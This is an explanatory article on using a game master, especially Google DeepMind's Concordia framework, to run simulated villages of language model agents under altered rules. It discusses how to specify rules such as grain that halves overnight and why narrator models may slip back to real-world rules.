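# Building Counterfactual Worlds for Language Model Agents with a Game Master

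## What a game master does in a simulation of language model agents

In a simulation of language model agents, the game master decides the outcomes of the agents' actions and tells the agents what they observe. It may be a language model, program code or both. Researchers took the name and the role from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. They use game masters to run villages, markets and other small worlds in which agents act by describing what they want to do in ordinary language. If the game master works from a written description of its world, researchers can easily change the world's rules by editing the description, although getting the game master to follow the rules is harder than writing them. For example, the description could say that grain rots once somebody has paid for it, or that a cart stops as soon as nobody is pushing it.

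### Agents before and after language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A language model agent's choices come from a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of human text to continue whatever text it receives. Because the model only produces text, a second program, the harness, assembles the prompt, keeps the agent's memories, passes on the action given in the model's output, and puts the result into the next prompt.

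Social scientists were simulating societies for decades before language model agents existed. In agent-based modelling, a researcher writes simple rules for individuals, lets many of them interact, and watches what happens to the group. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which places households from two groups on a grid. Each household moves away if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. No household wants a segregated town, but one tends to form, even when every household would accept being in a local minority.

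*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can show that a rule is sufficient to produce a pattern in the simulation, but this does not establish how people behave. Nor can the researcher infer the cause from the pattern alone, since different rules can produce the same pattern. But the researcher does know exactly what went into the agents. A household in Schelling's model has only a threshold, with no background knowledge about cities.

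A generative agent-based model is a simulation of interacting agents in which language models produce the agents' behaviour and often the environment's too. The agents can gossip, bargain and misunderstand each other in plain English, and they draw on broad background knowledge when making decisions. In one early system, Generative Agents, 25 agents lived in a simulated town. After a user suggested a Valentine's Day party, agents passed on invitations and attended.

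The rules also changed in kind, because a language model interprets a sentence, whereas Schelling's households simply execute their rule. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of one-sentence rules by adding them to agents' profiles in four simulated settings and comparing each run with a matched run without the rule. For 12 of the 23 rules, the 90% interval for the effect lay entirely in the predicted direction. In a game about paying into a common fund, different wordings of the same aversion to inequality could push contributions in opposite directions. A rule written in prose is therefore closer to an experimental treatment than to a program instruction, and its effect should be measured. There is no reason to expect a rule in a game master's prompt to be different.

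### The game master's job

Many simulations of language model agents use conventional software to run the environment. Project Sid put up to 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, where the game's code determines what happens when an agent swings a pickaxe. This works well for actions that a programmer foresaw. However, an agent that can write anything may try an action that the software has no function to handle, such as offering a song as payment for its taxes.

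Tabletop role-playing games solved this problem by having a person, the game master, determine the results of players' actions. D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, part of the official free rules of Dungeons & Dragons, describes play as a three-step loop. The Dungeon Master, as that game calls its game master, describes the situation, the players say what their characters want to do, and the Dungeon Master works out and describes the result, which usually leads to the next decision. A player can say that her character tries to pick a lock, but the Dungeon Master determines whether it opens, sometimes by calling for a dice roll. Under the rules, a specific exception overrides a general rule that it contradicts. For example, if a group has agreed that iron floats in its world, the Dungeon Master is supposed to have a sword float whenever someone drops one in a river.

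The loop works almost the same way in simulations. Suppose an agent, Mara, writes that she will push a loaded cart up the hill. The game master decides that the cart gets halfway and rolls back. It tells Mara this, but tells her neighbour, who is indoors, only that he hears a crash. Neither agent has any other access to the hill or the cart. If the game master leaves the crash out of its account on the next turn, the agents' world continues as if it had never happened.

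A language model that does this work in prose is a narrator. Code can take over parts of the job, such as subtracting the price of a loaf from a purse, and a game master made entirely of code would have no narrator. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) makes the game master responsible for every part of the story that the player characters' voluntary actions do not directly determine. A designer can let the language model invent all of it, hold the model to hard-coded limits, or choose any point in between.

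That paper describes the evolution of Concordia, the best-documented framework of this kind. Google DeepMind introduced Concordia in December 2023. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a software library for building generative agent-based models, with a game master to simulate the environment. Its developers now prefer "actor" to "agent" because they expect "agent" to become the name of a type of tech product. Researchers still use Concordia. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reports psychology experiments staged in it, and United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a web application for running Concordia simulations without writing code.

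The environment deserves as much scrutiny as the agents. *Artificial Institutions* (2026), which places language model agents in simulated markets, finds that their behaviour depends on the rules of exchange, and argues that results in this field always come from agents embedded in institutions, not from agents alone. In a simulation with a game master, an institution's rules hold only as far as the game master enforces them. If it neglects to enforce a law against theft, agents can steal without penalty. Language models make mistakes at this work even in an ordinary world. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models keep a world's state consistent with an unfolding story, and every model did worst at the causal relations between events.

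### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In causal inference, a counterfactual replays a past episode with one decision changed to find out what would have happened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which has three steps. Abduction uses the record of the episode to infer the hidden circumstances that produced it. Action replaces the decision under study and changes nothing else. Prediction runs the edited episode forward under the inferred circumstances. For example, if a robot grasps a cup from the left instead of the right, the cup may fall differently, but its weight must stay the same. If the weight also changed unnoticed, the difference could not be attributed to the grasp alone. For the same reason, researchers cannot simply look up other episodes in which someone happened to make the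 alternative decision, because those episodes may have differed in other ways too.

"Counterfactual" can also describe a world whose laws differ from ours, rather than what would have happened in some actual episode. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses the word for a world where force equals mass times velocity. In our physics, force equals mass times acceleration, so without friction, a steady push makes a cart keep speeding up, and a moving cart keeps rolling when nobody pushes it. In Zhang's world, a steady push gives a steady speed, twice the push gives twice the speed, and the cart stops as soon as the push ends.

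From here on, a counterfactual world means a simulated world with at least one physical or social rule that differs from ours. The altered rule might govern carts or grain, or it might govern debts, votes or promises. As in a replay, a researcher who compares an altered village with an ordinary one must keep everything else the same. If the altered village also has richer soil, a difference in behaviour may have nothing to do with the altered rule.

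### Why build a world with different rules

Zhang uses invented physics because language models have been trained on textbooks that describe real physics. A correct answer about falling bodies may come from reasoning or from memory, and the answer alone does not show which. In a world with an invented law, recalling the textbook gives the wrong answer. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) applies the same idea to 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, where a model has to propose experiments, study the resulting trajectories and work out the law. The strongest of eleven models passed only half of the worlds.

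Simulated societies have the same problem in a worse form. In Project Sid the agents became farmers, miners and guards, followed collectively adopted rules such as taxation, and spread religious ideas between settlements. Van Duijn and colleagues are cautious about reading this as a society organising itself, and describe the line between emergence and retrieval as thin. Human writing is full of farmers, guards, taxes and churches, so the agents may have retrieved the kind of village they had read about. In a familiar setting the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart, because an institution that humans developed to cope with scarcity and theft will often be a sensible response to simulated scarcity and theft. Agents will appoint a guard whether they are adapting to their circumstances or copying human texts.

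The two explanations lead to different predictions where the human institution would do harm. In a village where grain rots within a day of being sold but keeps all winter if given as a gift, a market destroys food. Agents that respond to what happens around them should trade less and give more after some sacks spoil. Agents that reproduce the villages in their training text should keep setting up stalls and haggling while the grain stores run down. The comparison is an otherwise identical village where sold grain keeps, since a fall in trade there would need some other explanation.

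Neither result would be conclusive. Agents that persist with the market may have failed to connect the rot with the sale, which is poor learning but not necessarily copying. Agents that turn to gifts may be copying human accounts of gift economies. An altered rule can even resemble a folk tale that the model has read many times. Still, the altered village tests the explanations in a way that the ordinary one cannot, and a researcher can try other rules that have fewer parallels in human writing.

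All of this assumes that the grain does rot. In Wiemann's worlds, a coded simulator computes every trajectory, so the rules hold and a model's mistaken belief about gravity has no effect on the orbits. A narrator can't guarantee that events will follow the world's rules.

### The narrator's prior

A model's prior is what it predicts from its training, before it receives the instructions for this world. The familiar rule is the real-world rule that an altered rule replaces. In the village, the familiar rule is that selling grain does nothing to the grain. A reversion is an outcome that follows the familiar rule where the altered rule requires something else. For example, if Mara buys a sack of grain on Monday, it is a reversion for the narrator to have her bake with it on Thursday. Baking with it an hour after the sale is not a reversion, because both rules allow it.

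The central worry about narrated counterfactual worlds is that the narrator learned from the same human texts as the agents, so it may make the altered world behave like ours. Zhang found models slipping back to standard physics in their calculations, and a narrator has to make similar judgements on every turn. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues value language models as game masters because they apply common sense to situations. In a simulated physical world, for example, their game master checks whether an agent's action is physically plausible. But the same common sense can lead a narrator to restore ordinary facts, such as that bought grain keeps. These reversions can be hard to notice because they read like ordinary life, and they can reverse the conclusion of the experiment. Suppose that sold grain does not survive under the written rule, but the narrator lets it survive. The agents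 see a market that feeds people, so they sensibly keep it. A researcher who assumes the narrator followed the rule will think the agents are clinging to a harmful institution because they copy humans, when it was the narrator that copied the human world.

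## Specifying a world whose rules differ from ours

The first task in building a counterfactual world is to write rules specific enough that somebody can detect when they are broken. "Grain spoils faster here than in our world" is a poor rule because it fits almost any report from the grain store, whether a tenth of the grain was lost overnight or all of it. "Stored grain halves every night" is much better. Under that rule, 16 sacks at dusk must become 8 by dawn, so a reviewer knows that a report of 15 is wrong.

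### Four kinds of altered rule

Changing a quantity keeps a familiar relationship but gives it a different number. Real grain also dwindles in storage because of damp and mice, so a world where all stored grain halves nightly differs from ours only in the rate. Changing a law alters what an outcome depends on. In our world, the amount of grain in a barn doesn't depend on who owned it yesterday, so a rule that connects the two is a new law, whatever numbers it contains.

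Designers can also remove a mechanism, for example with a rule that illness never passes from one person to another. Such a rule is easy to write but hard to check, because its effect shows only on turns where the removed mechanism would have acted. A narrator breaks the rule if it has a villager catch a fever from her sister, but a run in which nobody falls ill provides no evidence about whether the narrator would follow it. Removing a mechanism also has many consequences. Without contagion, for instance, quarantine has no purpose.

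A changed social rule alters what people owe, own or may do. It needs more care than a physical rule because it exists partly because people recognise it. The amount of grain can halve even if nobody believes it has, but whether a giver has a claim on a receiver depends on whether other people treat her as having one. The game master should not dictate the agents' opinions, so the designer has to restate the rule using things the game master does control, such as how background villagers react or what the village elder decides.

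### A village where idle grain halves

From here on, the example is a village invented for illustration. It has one altered physical rule and one altered social rule, which replace the rules about sold grain in the earlier examples.

- **Physical rule:** grain that has not changed hands since the previous night halves overnight, while grain that has changed hands keeps its amount.
- **Social rule:** a gift creates no claim on the receiver.

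Suppose Mara locks up 16 sacks after the harvest and nobody eats any. Her stock halves every night, so she has 1 sack left after the fourth. Now suppose that she and her neighbour Tomas, who also has 16 sacks, exchange their entire stocks every day. Grain that has changed hands that day doesn't halve overnight, so each of them still has 16 sacks after four nights. The exchange would be pointless in our world, but in this village it leaves each neighbour with 16 sacks instead of 1, so private saving is ruinous.

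Exchanging part of the stock protects only that part. If each neighbour passes on a share *s* of the stock every day and receives the same amount back, the exchanged share keeps its full size overnight and the rest halves. The stock after *n* nights is therefore 16 × ((1 + *s*)/2)ⁿ. After four nights, about 5 sacks remain if half the stock is exchanged each day, and about 13 if nine-tenths is.

The social rule affects who can rely on whom. If Mara gives Tomas her 16 sacks, the gift counts as a change of hands and the sacks survive the night. But she now has no grain and no claim to any. Tomas wakes up with 24 sacks, Mara's 16 and the 8 left of his own. If he keeps them, he will have 12 the next morning, so he has a good reason to pass them on, but not to Mara in particular. A swap they agree on in advance is different, because neither side is making a gift.

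### Scope, numbers, boundary cases and test turns

In the second stage of Zhang's physics test, a model has to rewrite the rules it has inferred so that a third party could apply them, with explicit definitions, scopes and boundary cases. Someone designing a simulated world should write its rules to the same standard.

The scope is what the rule covers, where and when. Suppose the village rule covers grain but not flour. Agents could then mill the whole harvest on the first evening and store the flour, which would defeat the experiment because private saving would not be ruinous. The rule should therefore cover grain, flour and bread everywhere in the village at midnight every night, but not crops still standing in the field.

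Stating the rule as a number makes small departures from it visible, such as a narrator reporting that Mara's pile looks "a little smaller". But "halves" doesn't fully specify the rule, because the order of events can matter too. Suppose Mara's household eats one sack a day. If they eat before the halving, 16 sacks feed them for four days. If the halving comes first, they have only an eighth of a sack left for the fourth day. The designer has to choose one order and say whether the simulation keeps fractions of a sack or rounds them.

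Boundary cases are situations where a reasonable person could apply the rule either way, such as a theft, or a sack that goes to Tomas at noon and comes back to Mara before dusk. In this village both count as changes of hands, while moving a sack from Mara's house to her own barn does not. Another designer could decide differently, but if the designer hasn't decided by the time an agent tries one of these, the narrator will have to.

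Each rule also needs a list of turns on which the altered and familiar rules predict different outcomes. Some for the village are:

| What happens | Outcome under the familiar rule | Outcome under the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mara leaves 16 sacks untouched overnight | 16 sacks | 8 sacks |
| Mara moves 16 sacks to her own barn before dark | 16 sacks | 8 sacks |
| Mara passes 6 of her 16 sacks to Tomas and counts the rest next morning | 10 sacks | 5 sacks |
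| Tomas locks up 10 sacks and comes back after two nights | 10 sacks | 2.5 sacks |
| Tomas refuses to lend Mara his cart a week after she gave him grain | Neighbours call him ungrateful | Neighbours treat it like any other refusal |

A more obvious test than the one in the last row would have Mara ask a court to make Tomas return the gift. But a real court would usually refuse too, so its refusal would not distinguish the two rules. In our world the obligation is informal. People expect a favour in return and think less of someone who never offers one. No number naturally describes this rule, but the designer can specify a comparison instead. Background villagers should treat Tomas's refusal the same way whether or not Mara gave him anything beforehand.

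The table omits daily exchange because exchanged grain keeps its amount under both rules. A narrator that no longer applies the altered rule will still report those turns correctly. If the agents adapt well and trade everything each day, the run may therefore contain no evidence about whether the narrator was following the physical rule. This is a good reason for researchers to prepare probes, which are turns with a known correct outcome used to test the game master, rather than wait for useful turns to come up. A narrator could also make the opposite mistake and halve grain that had changed hands. This would not be a reversion, since the familiar rule would have kept the grain too.

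### Why no list of rules is complete

Suppose Mara and Tomas put all their sacks in one barn and agree that the grain belongs to both of them. The physical rule depends on grain changing hands, so somebody has to decide who holds it. If each of them holds half, they might save everything by announcing every afternoon that they have swapped halves. If they hold it jointly, nothing they do between themselves counts as a change of hands, and the store loses half its grain. The holder might also be whoever has the key, and then they need only pass the key to each other every evening. The rule as written allows all three readings.

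The designer can add a definition, for example that a person holds a sack from the moment they physically take it until somebody else does. This settles who holds the sacks in the shared barn, since announcements and keys no longer matter, but not who holds Mara's sacks when she hires a porter to carry them around the yard. The designer could exclude hired porters, but then has to say whether Mara's adult son counts as one when she pays him in bread.

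Each definition introduces words that are themselves imprecise, and agents that can attempt anything will find cases the definitions don't cover. The agents in this village also have a reason to look for such cases, because half of all idle grain disappears every night. The game master will have to decide some of these cases without a written rule, so it needs another basis for its decisions.

### How readers fill the gaps in a story

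Philosophers of fiction have studied a similar problem, since no novel can list every fact about its world. Flaubert doesn't need to tell readers that Charles Bovary has two legs. David Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978) explains what makes such unstated things true in a story by using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The relevant worlds are those where somebody tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if at least one of these worlds where it holds differs less from our world than any of them where it fails. A world where Charles has one leg contains a departure from the ordinary that the text doesn't require, so in the novel he has two.

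Lewis also offered a second version, which measures closeness to the world as the story's original community believed it to be. If a healer in a simulated medieval village bleeds a feverish child, the treatment is useless under the first version, as it is in reality, but might work under the second because people at the time thought it did.

Readers imagine a fictional world to be as close to the actual one as the text allows. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan gave this idea its usual name, the principle of minimal departure, in 1980. *Possible Worlds*, an entry in a handbook of narratology, gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as an ordinary horse except for its wings.

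Readers supply social rules in the same way. Ryan, in *Possible Worlds and Cognition* (2025), discusses a scene where an innkeeper asks Don Quixote for money. Don Quixote has none, because he has never read of a knight errant carrying any. The innkeeper answers that the romances leave it out only because it is obvious. Ryan agrees with him about Cervantes's novel, where readers can assume that guests pay, as at real inns, because the text would say so if the inns were free. But she thinks he may go too far in assuming that the romances contain inns.

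There is evidence that readers rely on the real world in this way. Friend's *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* describes an experiment in which Weisberg and Goodstein asked people whether facts that three stories never mentioned were true in those stories. Readers accepted about three-quarters of the scientific facts for the realistic story but only around half for the less realistic ones. Even in the strangest story, they accepted over a quarter of the social conventions, such as the rule that picking one's nose is rude.

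In a second experiment that Friend describes, Graesser and colleagues used chapters of a novel in which time runs in a circle, runs backwards or stands still. Most readers could judge statements that fitted ordinary time. When a statement depended on the altered time, only readers with training in literature had any success, and the others did not do significantly better than chance. Human reviewers may therefore miss a narrator's reversion to ordinary rules for the same reason that the narrator made it. Checking transcripts against outcomes worked out beforehand is safer than relying on reviewers to notice that something is off.

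### Where minimal departure runs into trouble

A world designer needs something like minimal departure, because no one can write down every ordinary fact, such as that water runs downhill or that Mara has two hands. But it is hard to know how far an altered rule reaches. Friend distinguishes two ways of filling the gaps. Under the Reality Principle, readers work out what else would be true if the story's explicit facts were true. Under the Reality Assumption, they start with everything that is actually true and remove only what the work excludes. Friend defends the Reality Assumption as the starting point for reading any fiction.

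The Reality Principle and the Reality Assumption produce different villages. If idle grain had always halved overnight, people would probably never have built granaries or learned to save for a bad year, so the Reality Principle seems to remove both. The Reality Assumption keeps the granaries unless something in the description rules them out. A designer can avoid the problem by stating that the altered rule began this morning and that everyone in the village knows about it. The granaries can then stay, although they no longer protect anything.

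Genre causes a different problem. Oxford University Press' *The plot thins* notes that a pale man in a horror story who has pointed teeth and hates garlic and sunlight is usually a vampire, even if the author never uses the word. The closest match in the actual world would be an anaemic with bad teeth. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, allowed for something like this by letting audiences combine several stories, so that a dragon can breathe fire because other dragons do. Ryan also accepts that readers draw on what they know of a genre. A narrator might therefore fill gaps in the village's story from fables. Grain that disappears when people hoard it sounds like a punishment for greed, so a narrator could easily add a miser who learns his lesson, even though nothing in the rules calls for one. A check for familiar outcomes might not catch this addition.

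The critic Thomas Pavel suggested that readers of very strange fiction expect maximal departure instead. Ryan replies that this gives the imagination no guidance, since nobody can say whether a cow or a rainbow is more unlike an insect. A designer who tells a narrator that "everything is different here" will run into the same problem.

Other critics complain that minimal departure fills stories with irrelevant facts, such as Venezuela's oil exports in a novel about an Edinburgh schoolteacher. Ryan answers that the principle mainly rules out interpretations. It rules out a reading of *Madame Bovary* in which Bordeaux is not in France, but readers don't have to think about Bordeaux, and they may give Emma whatever eye colour they like. The critics' objection matters less for simulations, where unused facts do no harm.

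The theorist Lubomír Doležel argued that fictional worlds have real gaps. On his view, there is no answer to how many children Lady Macbeth had, because the play never specifies a number. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, take the opposite position, that there is a fact even about the number of hairs on Sherlock Holmes's head. Unlike a novelist, a game master often can't leave such questions open, because once an agent opens a barn and counts the sacks inside, the game master has to supply a number.

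Stories can also contradict themselves. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. Lewis came to favour treating each location as true in the stories, while denying that Watson had both wounds. When a world description contradicts itself in this way, the narrator has to choose which sentence to follow. Suppose the background text mentions a widow who lived all winter on grain she had stored. If the narrator lets Mara do the same, it follows one part of the description and breaks another. A designer should therefore check the background text against the rules, particularly any text that a language model wrote.

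### Designers borrow from the familiar too

People who invent worlds also start from what they know. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked participants to invent animals for a distant planet. Their creatures tended to have eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when Ward asked participants to use their wildest imagination. When he asked for feathered creatures, participants who later said they had relied on birds were more likely to have produced birdlike ones. He found the same tendency among science fiction authors. Ward and Cynthia Sifonis later told participants to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals, and got similar results.

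A later experiment by Ward's group looked at where the ideas came from. Seventy-one students drew an animal from a planet very different from Earth and labelled its parts. After handing in the drawings, they wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal. A separate group of 30 students had listed the first 20 real animals that came to mind, and the animals that appeared on many of those lists tended to be the ones the first group used.

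The wording of the task may account for part of this. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* argues that studies of this type use materials that bring familiar examples to mind. Asking for an "animal" does suggest dogs and horses, but a designer writing a "village" is in much the same position, since the word suggests a market, an inn and a family in each house. Drawings are only loosely analogous to rule lists, but the comparison suggests a useful check. The designer can ask whether each institution in the description would make sense under the altered rules, and whether it is there on purpose.

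### What to fix in writing before the first run

Zhang locked the test's predictions before running it. World designers should do the same with their rules, because a researcher who settles boundary cases after seeing the results can, without meaning to, settle them in favour of a preferred conclusion. For the village, the document should contain:

- Both altered rules and the familiar rules they replace, with the scope, the midnight halving, the order of eating and halving, and the treatment of fractions.
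- The definition of holding a sack, and the decisions about theft, same-day returns and hired porters.
- When the rules began, and what each agent knows about them at the start.
- What fills the remaining gaps. "As in the actual world, unless an altered rule implies otherwise" is a reasonable default, but a historical setting also needs a choice between the facts and what people believed at the time.
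- The list of turns on which the rules disagree, with both outcomes worked out.
- A description of the comparison village, identical except for the rule under study. Since the example alters two rules, a researcher who wants to separate their effects needs villages with only one of them changed.
- Who decides a case that the document does not cover. That person or program should record the decision and apply it to every later case of the same kind, in every run. Otherwise Mara's porter might save her grain on Tuesday and lose half of it on Thursday.

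## How Concordia turns an attempted action into an event

In Concordia, a written rule affects what happens only if its text reaches the language model in a prompt or if somebody has programmed it into the game master. In the original 2023 design, Vezhnevets and colleagues have the game master answer four questions over and over:

1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what event results from what a player is doing?
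3. What do the players observe of the event?
4. How does the event change the grounded variables?

A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money or votes, that the simulation records and checks in code. The answer to the second question is an event statement, the game master's sentence describing the result of an attempted action. If an agent tries to buy bread, the event statement might be that the baker had already closed. Attempted actions, event statements and observations are all written in ordinary English.

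### Components and memory

Agents and game masters consist of reusable modules called components, which supply memory, state, rules or a reasoning step. Each component has a state, written as a short text such as "Ana is at home". Some components produce this text by prompting the language model to summarise what has happened, while others run conventional code. For example, a hunger component could count the calories an agent has eaten.

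A complete record of events would soon be too long for a prompt, so Concordia uses an associative memory, a design borrowed from the Generative Agents town. A text embedder turns each memory into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a component needs information, it retrieves the memories whose numbers are closest to those of its query.

Associative memory is a risky place to keep an altered rule. If the sentence about idle grain is one memory among hundreds, a query about Ana's front door may not retrieve it, and the narrator will write the next event without the rule in its prompt. A component with fixed text that goes into every prompt is safer. Bugs can also cause memory to fail. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the project's release notes, lists a June 2024 fix for a bug that occasionally made the associative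 memory lose entries.

### The sampling equations

Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the cycle with four equations. The first gives the agent's action:

*a*ₜ ~ *p*( · | *f*ᵃ(**z**ₜ) )

The language model *p* assigns a probability to every text that could come next, and the dot stands for that text. The vertical bar means "given", and everything after it goes into the prompt. The symbol ~ means that the action *a*ₜ is a sample from those probabilities. **z**ₜ contains the states of all the agent's components at time step *t*. The formatting function *f*ᵃ turns these states into a prompt, in the simplest case by joining them end to end. The agent's action is therefore the text the model produces when prompted with the component states and a question such as "What would Ana do next?"

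The second equation updates a component:

*z*ⁱₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *f*ⁱ(**z**ₜ, **m**ₜ) )

The new state of component *i* is again sampled from the model, in response to a query that the component's formatting function *f*ⁱ builds from the current component states and the memory **m**ₜ. The memory holds everything recorded so far, including the latest observations. Agents and game masters both update their components this way.

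The third equation produces the event statement *e*ₜ:

*e*ₜ ~ *p*( · | *f*ᵉ(**z**ₜ), *a*ₜ )

In this equation **z**ₜ contains the game master's components, not the agent's. They describe the state of the world, and *f*ᵉ arranges them into a prompt alongside the attempted action *a*ₜ. The game master stores the resulting event statement in its memory and updates its components. It then tells the players what they perceive:

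*o*ⁱₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *f*ᵒ(**z**ₜ₊₁) )

The index *i* now refers to a player, *o*ⁱₜ₊₁ is that player's observation, and *f*ᵒ formats the updated components for generating it. If the game master judges that a player didn't notice the event, it sends that player nothing.

The third equation shows why a narrator can break a rule it has just read. The rule is part of the text in *f*ᵉ(**z**ₜ), so it changes the probabilities of events but doesn't exclude any of them. If a narrator has a 95% chance of following the grain rule on each turn where it matters, independently of the other turns, it has about a 5% chance of never slipping in a run with 60 such turns.

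The fourth equation creates a second risk because it does not include the event statement. Players learn about an event only through the memory and the updated components. If the event statement specifies that 8 sacks are left but a component summarises this as "Ana's grain is in the granary", the model may have to supply the number again when it writes Ana's observation, and could supply a different one.

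### Ana's turn, call by call

Suppose that Ana, a neighbour of Mara and Tomas, has 16 sacks of grain at home. The experimenter has given the game master four components. One always returns the village's rules, another keeps the time, a third records where everybody is, and the fourth records how much grain each villager holds. It is six in the evening, and the clock moves forward twelve hours once every villager has acted. In the 2023 design, the game master deals with the players one at a time in random order. When it reaches Ana, it makes these calls:

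| Call | What happens | What the experimenter fixes | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Every component refreshes its text | The rules, the clock and the starting stocks | Any summary of earlier events |
| Partial state | Ana learns that she is at home with 16 sacks, but not what Tomas has | Which facts each component reveals to whom | Nothing, if code writes the message |
| Act | Ana's agent answers that she carries her 16 sacks to the granary and locks them in | The question, and the components in Ana's prompt | The whole action |
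| Update before event | The components take in the attempt, and code can reject it if Ana tries to store 20 sacks | The limits that code enforces | An interpretation of the attempt, where code doesn't provide one |
| Chain of reasoning | The game master collects the components' states, works through a series of questions and writes that Ana locked 16 sacks in the granary | The questions, and the text that accompanies them | Whether the lock works, who is nearby and any other detail |
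| Update after event | The components adjust to the event, and anyone who saw Ana may get an observation | Which quantities the simulation records | Who noticed, and any new amounts that code doesn't calculate |

The game master then asks each component whether the simulation should end, and one yes is enough to stop it.

This turn can't produce a reversion in the amount of grain, because the granary should hold 16 sacks at six in the evening under both the altered and the familiar rule. But the narrator can still add a detail that conflicts with the altered rule, such as that Ana locked up her grain "where it would keep until spring". That phrase goes into memory, and a later prompt may contain both the phrase and the altered rule, which contradicts it.

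The bigger problem is that the game master writes event statements in response to agents' actions, but idle grain halves at midnight because nobody has done anything with it, so no turn covers the change. If the experimenter has programmed the halving into the grain component, the component can change 16 to 8 when the game master calls for updates the next morning. If not, the component still reports 16. When Ana opens the granary, the narrator has to work out that a night has passed, that the grain didn't change hands, and that the recorded number is therefore out of date. A grounded variable that nobody has programmed to follow the altered rule can make the narrator more likely to revert to the ordinary one, because it puts the familiar answer in the prompt.

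Code can also store a number that it didn't calculate. Concordia has an inventory component for tracking possessions. According to the release notes that Ecosyste.ms copied, the developers improved its "inventory calculation prompt" in June 2024, and in September they added an option, off by default, to stop the component from increasing the amount of an item. The calculation prompt suggests that a language model does at least some of the arithmetic. A reviewer of a published simulation should therefore ask what updates each grounded variable.

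When an event breaks a rule, the logs can help find the cause. For agents, Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend saving the component states behind every action and checking whether the action was reasonable given those states. If it wasn't, the problem lies in the language model; otherwise, it lies in the components. The same check works for a game master. If the prompt contained the grain rule and Ana still found 16 sacks in the morning, the model failed to apply it. If the rule was missing from the prompt, a better model might have made the same mistake.

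### What the event-writing step asks for

The choice of questions in the chain of reasoning matters a great deal in a counterfactual world. In an ordinary village, the most plausible outcome of locking up grain is also the correct one, so it makes little difference whether the narrator is asked for the plausible outcome or the correct one. In Ana's village, asking what would plausibly happen can lead the narrator to keep all 16 sacks, while asking what the village's rules require at least directs it to the relevant text.

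The introduction to the code repository, Google DeepMind's *Concordia* (2023), repeats the 2023 paper's statement that the game master checks whether actions are physically plausible. This check is a sensible default for simulations of ordinary life, but it doesn't specify which world's physics the game master should use.

Traces of these questions also appear in the documentation for United Nations University's no-code builder, which lists the kinds of message in a running simulation's log. The game master's messages include "putative events" and the question "Would they do it?" The first suggests that the game master drafts an event before settling on it. The second probably comes from a step that checks whether other characters would behave as the draft says, for example whether Tomas would help Ana carry her sacks. Checking what is likely given a person's character is a good way to stop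 the narrator from taking over other agents' decisions, but it doesn't test whether the grain followed the altered rule.

The prompt wording also changes between releases. In September 2024, for example, the developers revised a game master prompt to reduce equivocation. Anyone building a counterfactual world should therefore read the prompts in the installed version, starting with the repository's `thought_chains` folder, which contains the reasoning steps. The builder can replace any request for a plausible or likely outcome with a request for the outcome under the stated rules, and should keep a copy of the final wording with the results.

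### Nested games

Some events need more detail than others. In a simulated fishing village, an hour per turn may be fine for social life but too coarse for fishing. Concordia handles this with nested games, in which a component starts a second game master with its own clock and temporarily hands control to it. When the fishing trip ends, the second game master returns a set of memories to the first, which resumes the village simulation. The original examples use the same technique for conversations and phone apps.

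A nested game master needs the altered rules too. Suppose Ana and Tomas start haggling over grain, and a conversation game master takes over without the rule component. Background characters may then advise Ana to hold out for a better price next month, which would be sensible in an ordinary market but not under this village's rules. The main game master receives the conversation as memories, with nothing to indicate that the advice is wrong. Since October 2024, builders have been able to give the conversation game master its own memory and additional components, so they can include the rules there.

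### The 2025 redesign

Version 2.0.0, released in July 2025, reorganised the library along the lines of a video game engine. Every participant, including the game master, is now an entity, which is little more than a name and a collection of components. In their 2025 paper on the redesign, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two main calls, "observe" and "act". When an entity has to act, each of its context components contributes text, and exactly one acting component turns that text into a single decision. The context components can then react to the decision.

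One purpose of using components is to separate engineering from design. An engineer writes and tests a component once, and a designer can then combine components without writing new low-level code. For counterfactual worlds, the main benefit is a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can build the altered village and the ordinary one from the same components, changing only the one that contains the rule under study. This removes one source of accidental differences, but the villages may still differ in other ways, since a new rule text could affect the narrator's writing in general.

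A separate part of the software, the engine, runs the loop. It asks the agents for actions and asks the game master to resolve them. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe three kinds of play:

- **Sequential:** agents take turns, in an order that the designer fixes or the game master chooses. This suits conversation.
- **Simultaneous:** all agents act within the same time step, as when traders submit their orders together.
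- **Asynchronous:** agents act whenever they like, as people do on social media.

The choice between sequential and simultaneous play can affect who has grain at midnight. In sequential play, Tomas can see that Ana has given her sacks away before he decides what to do with his own. In simultaneous play, Ana and Tomas may both try to take the same sack from a third neighbour, and the game master has to decide who gets it. If the rule document doesn't cover this case, the narrator chooses, and its choice determines which transfer counts as having happened.

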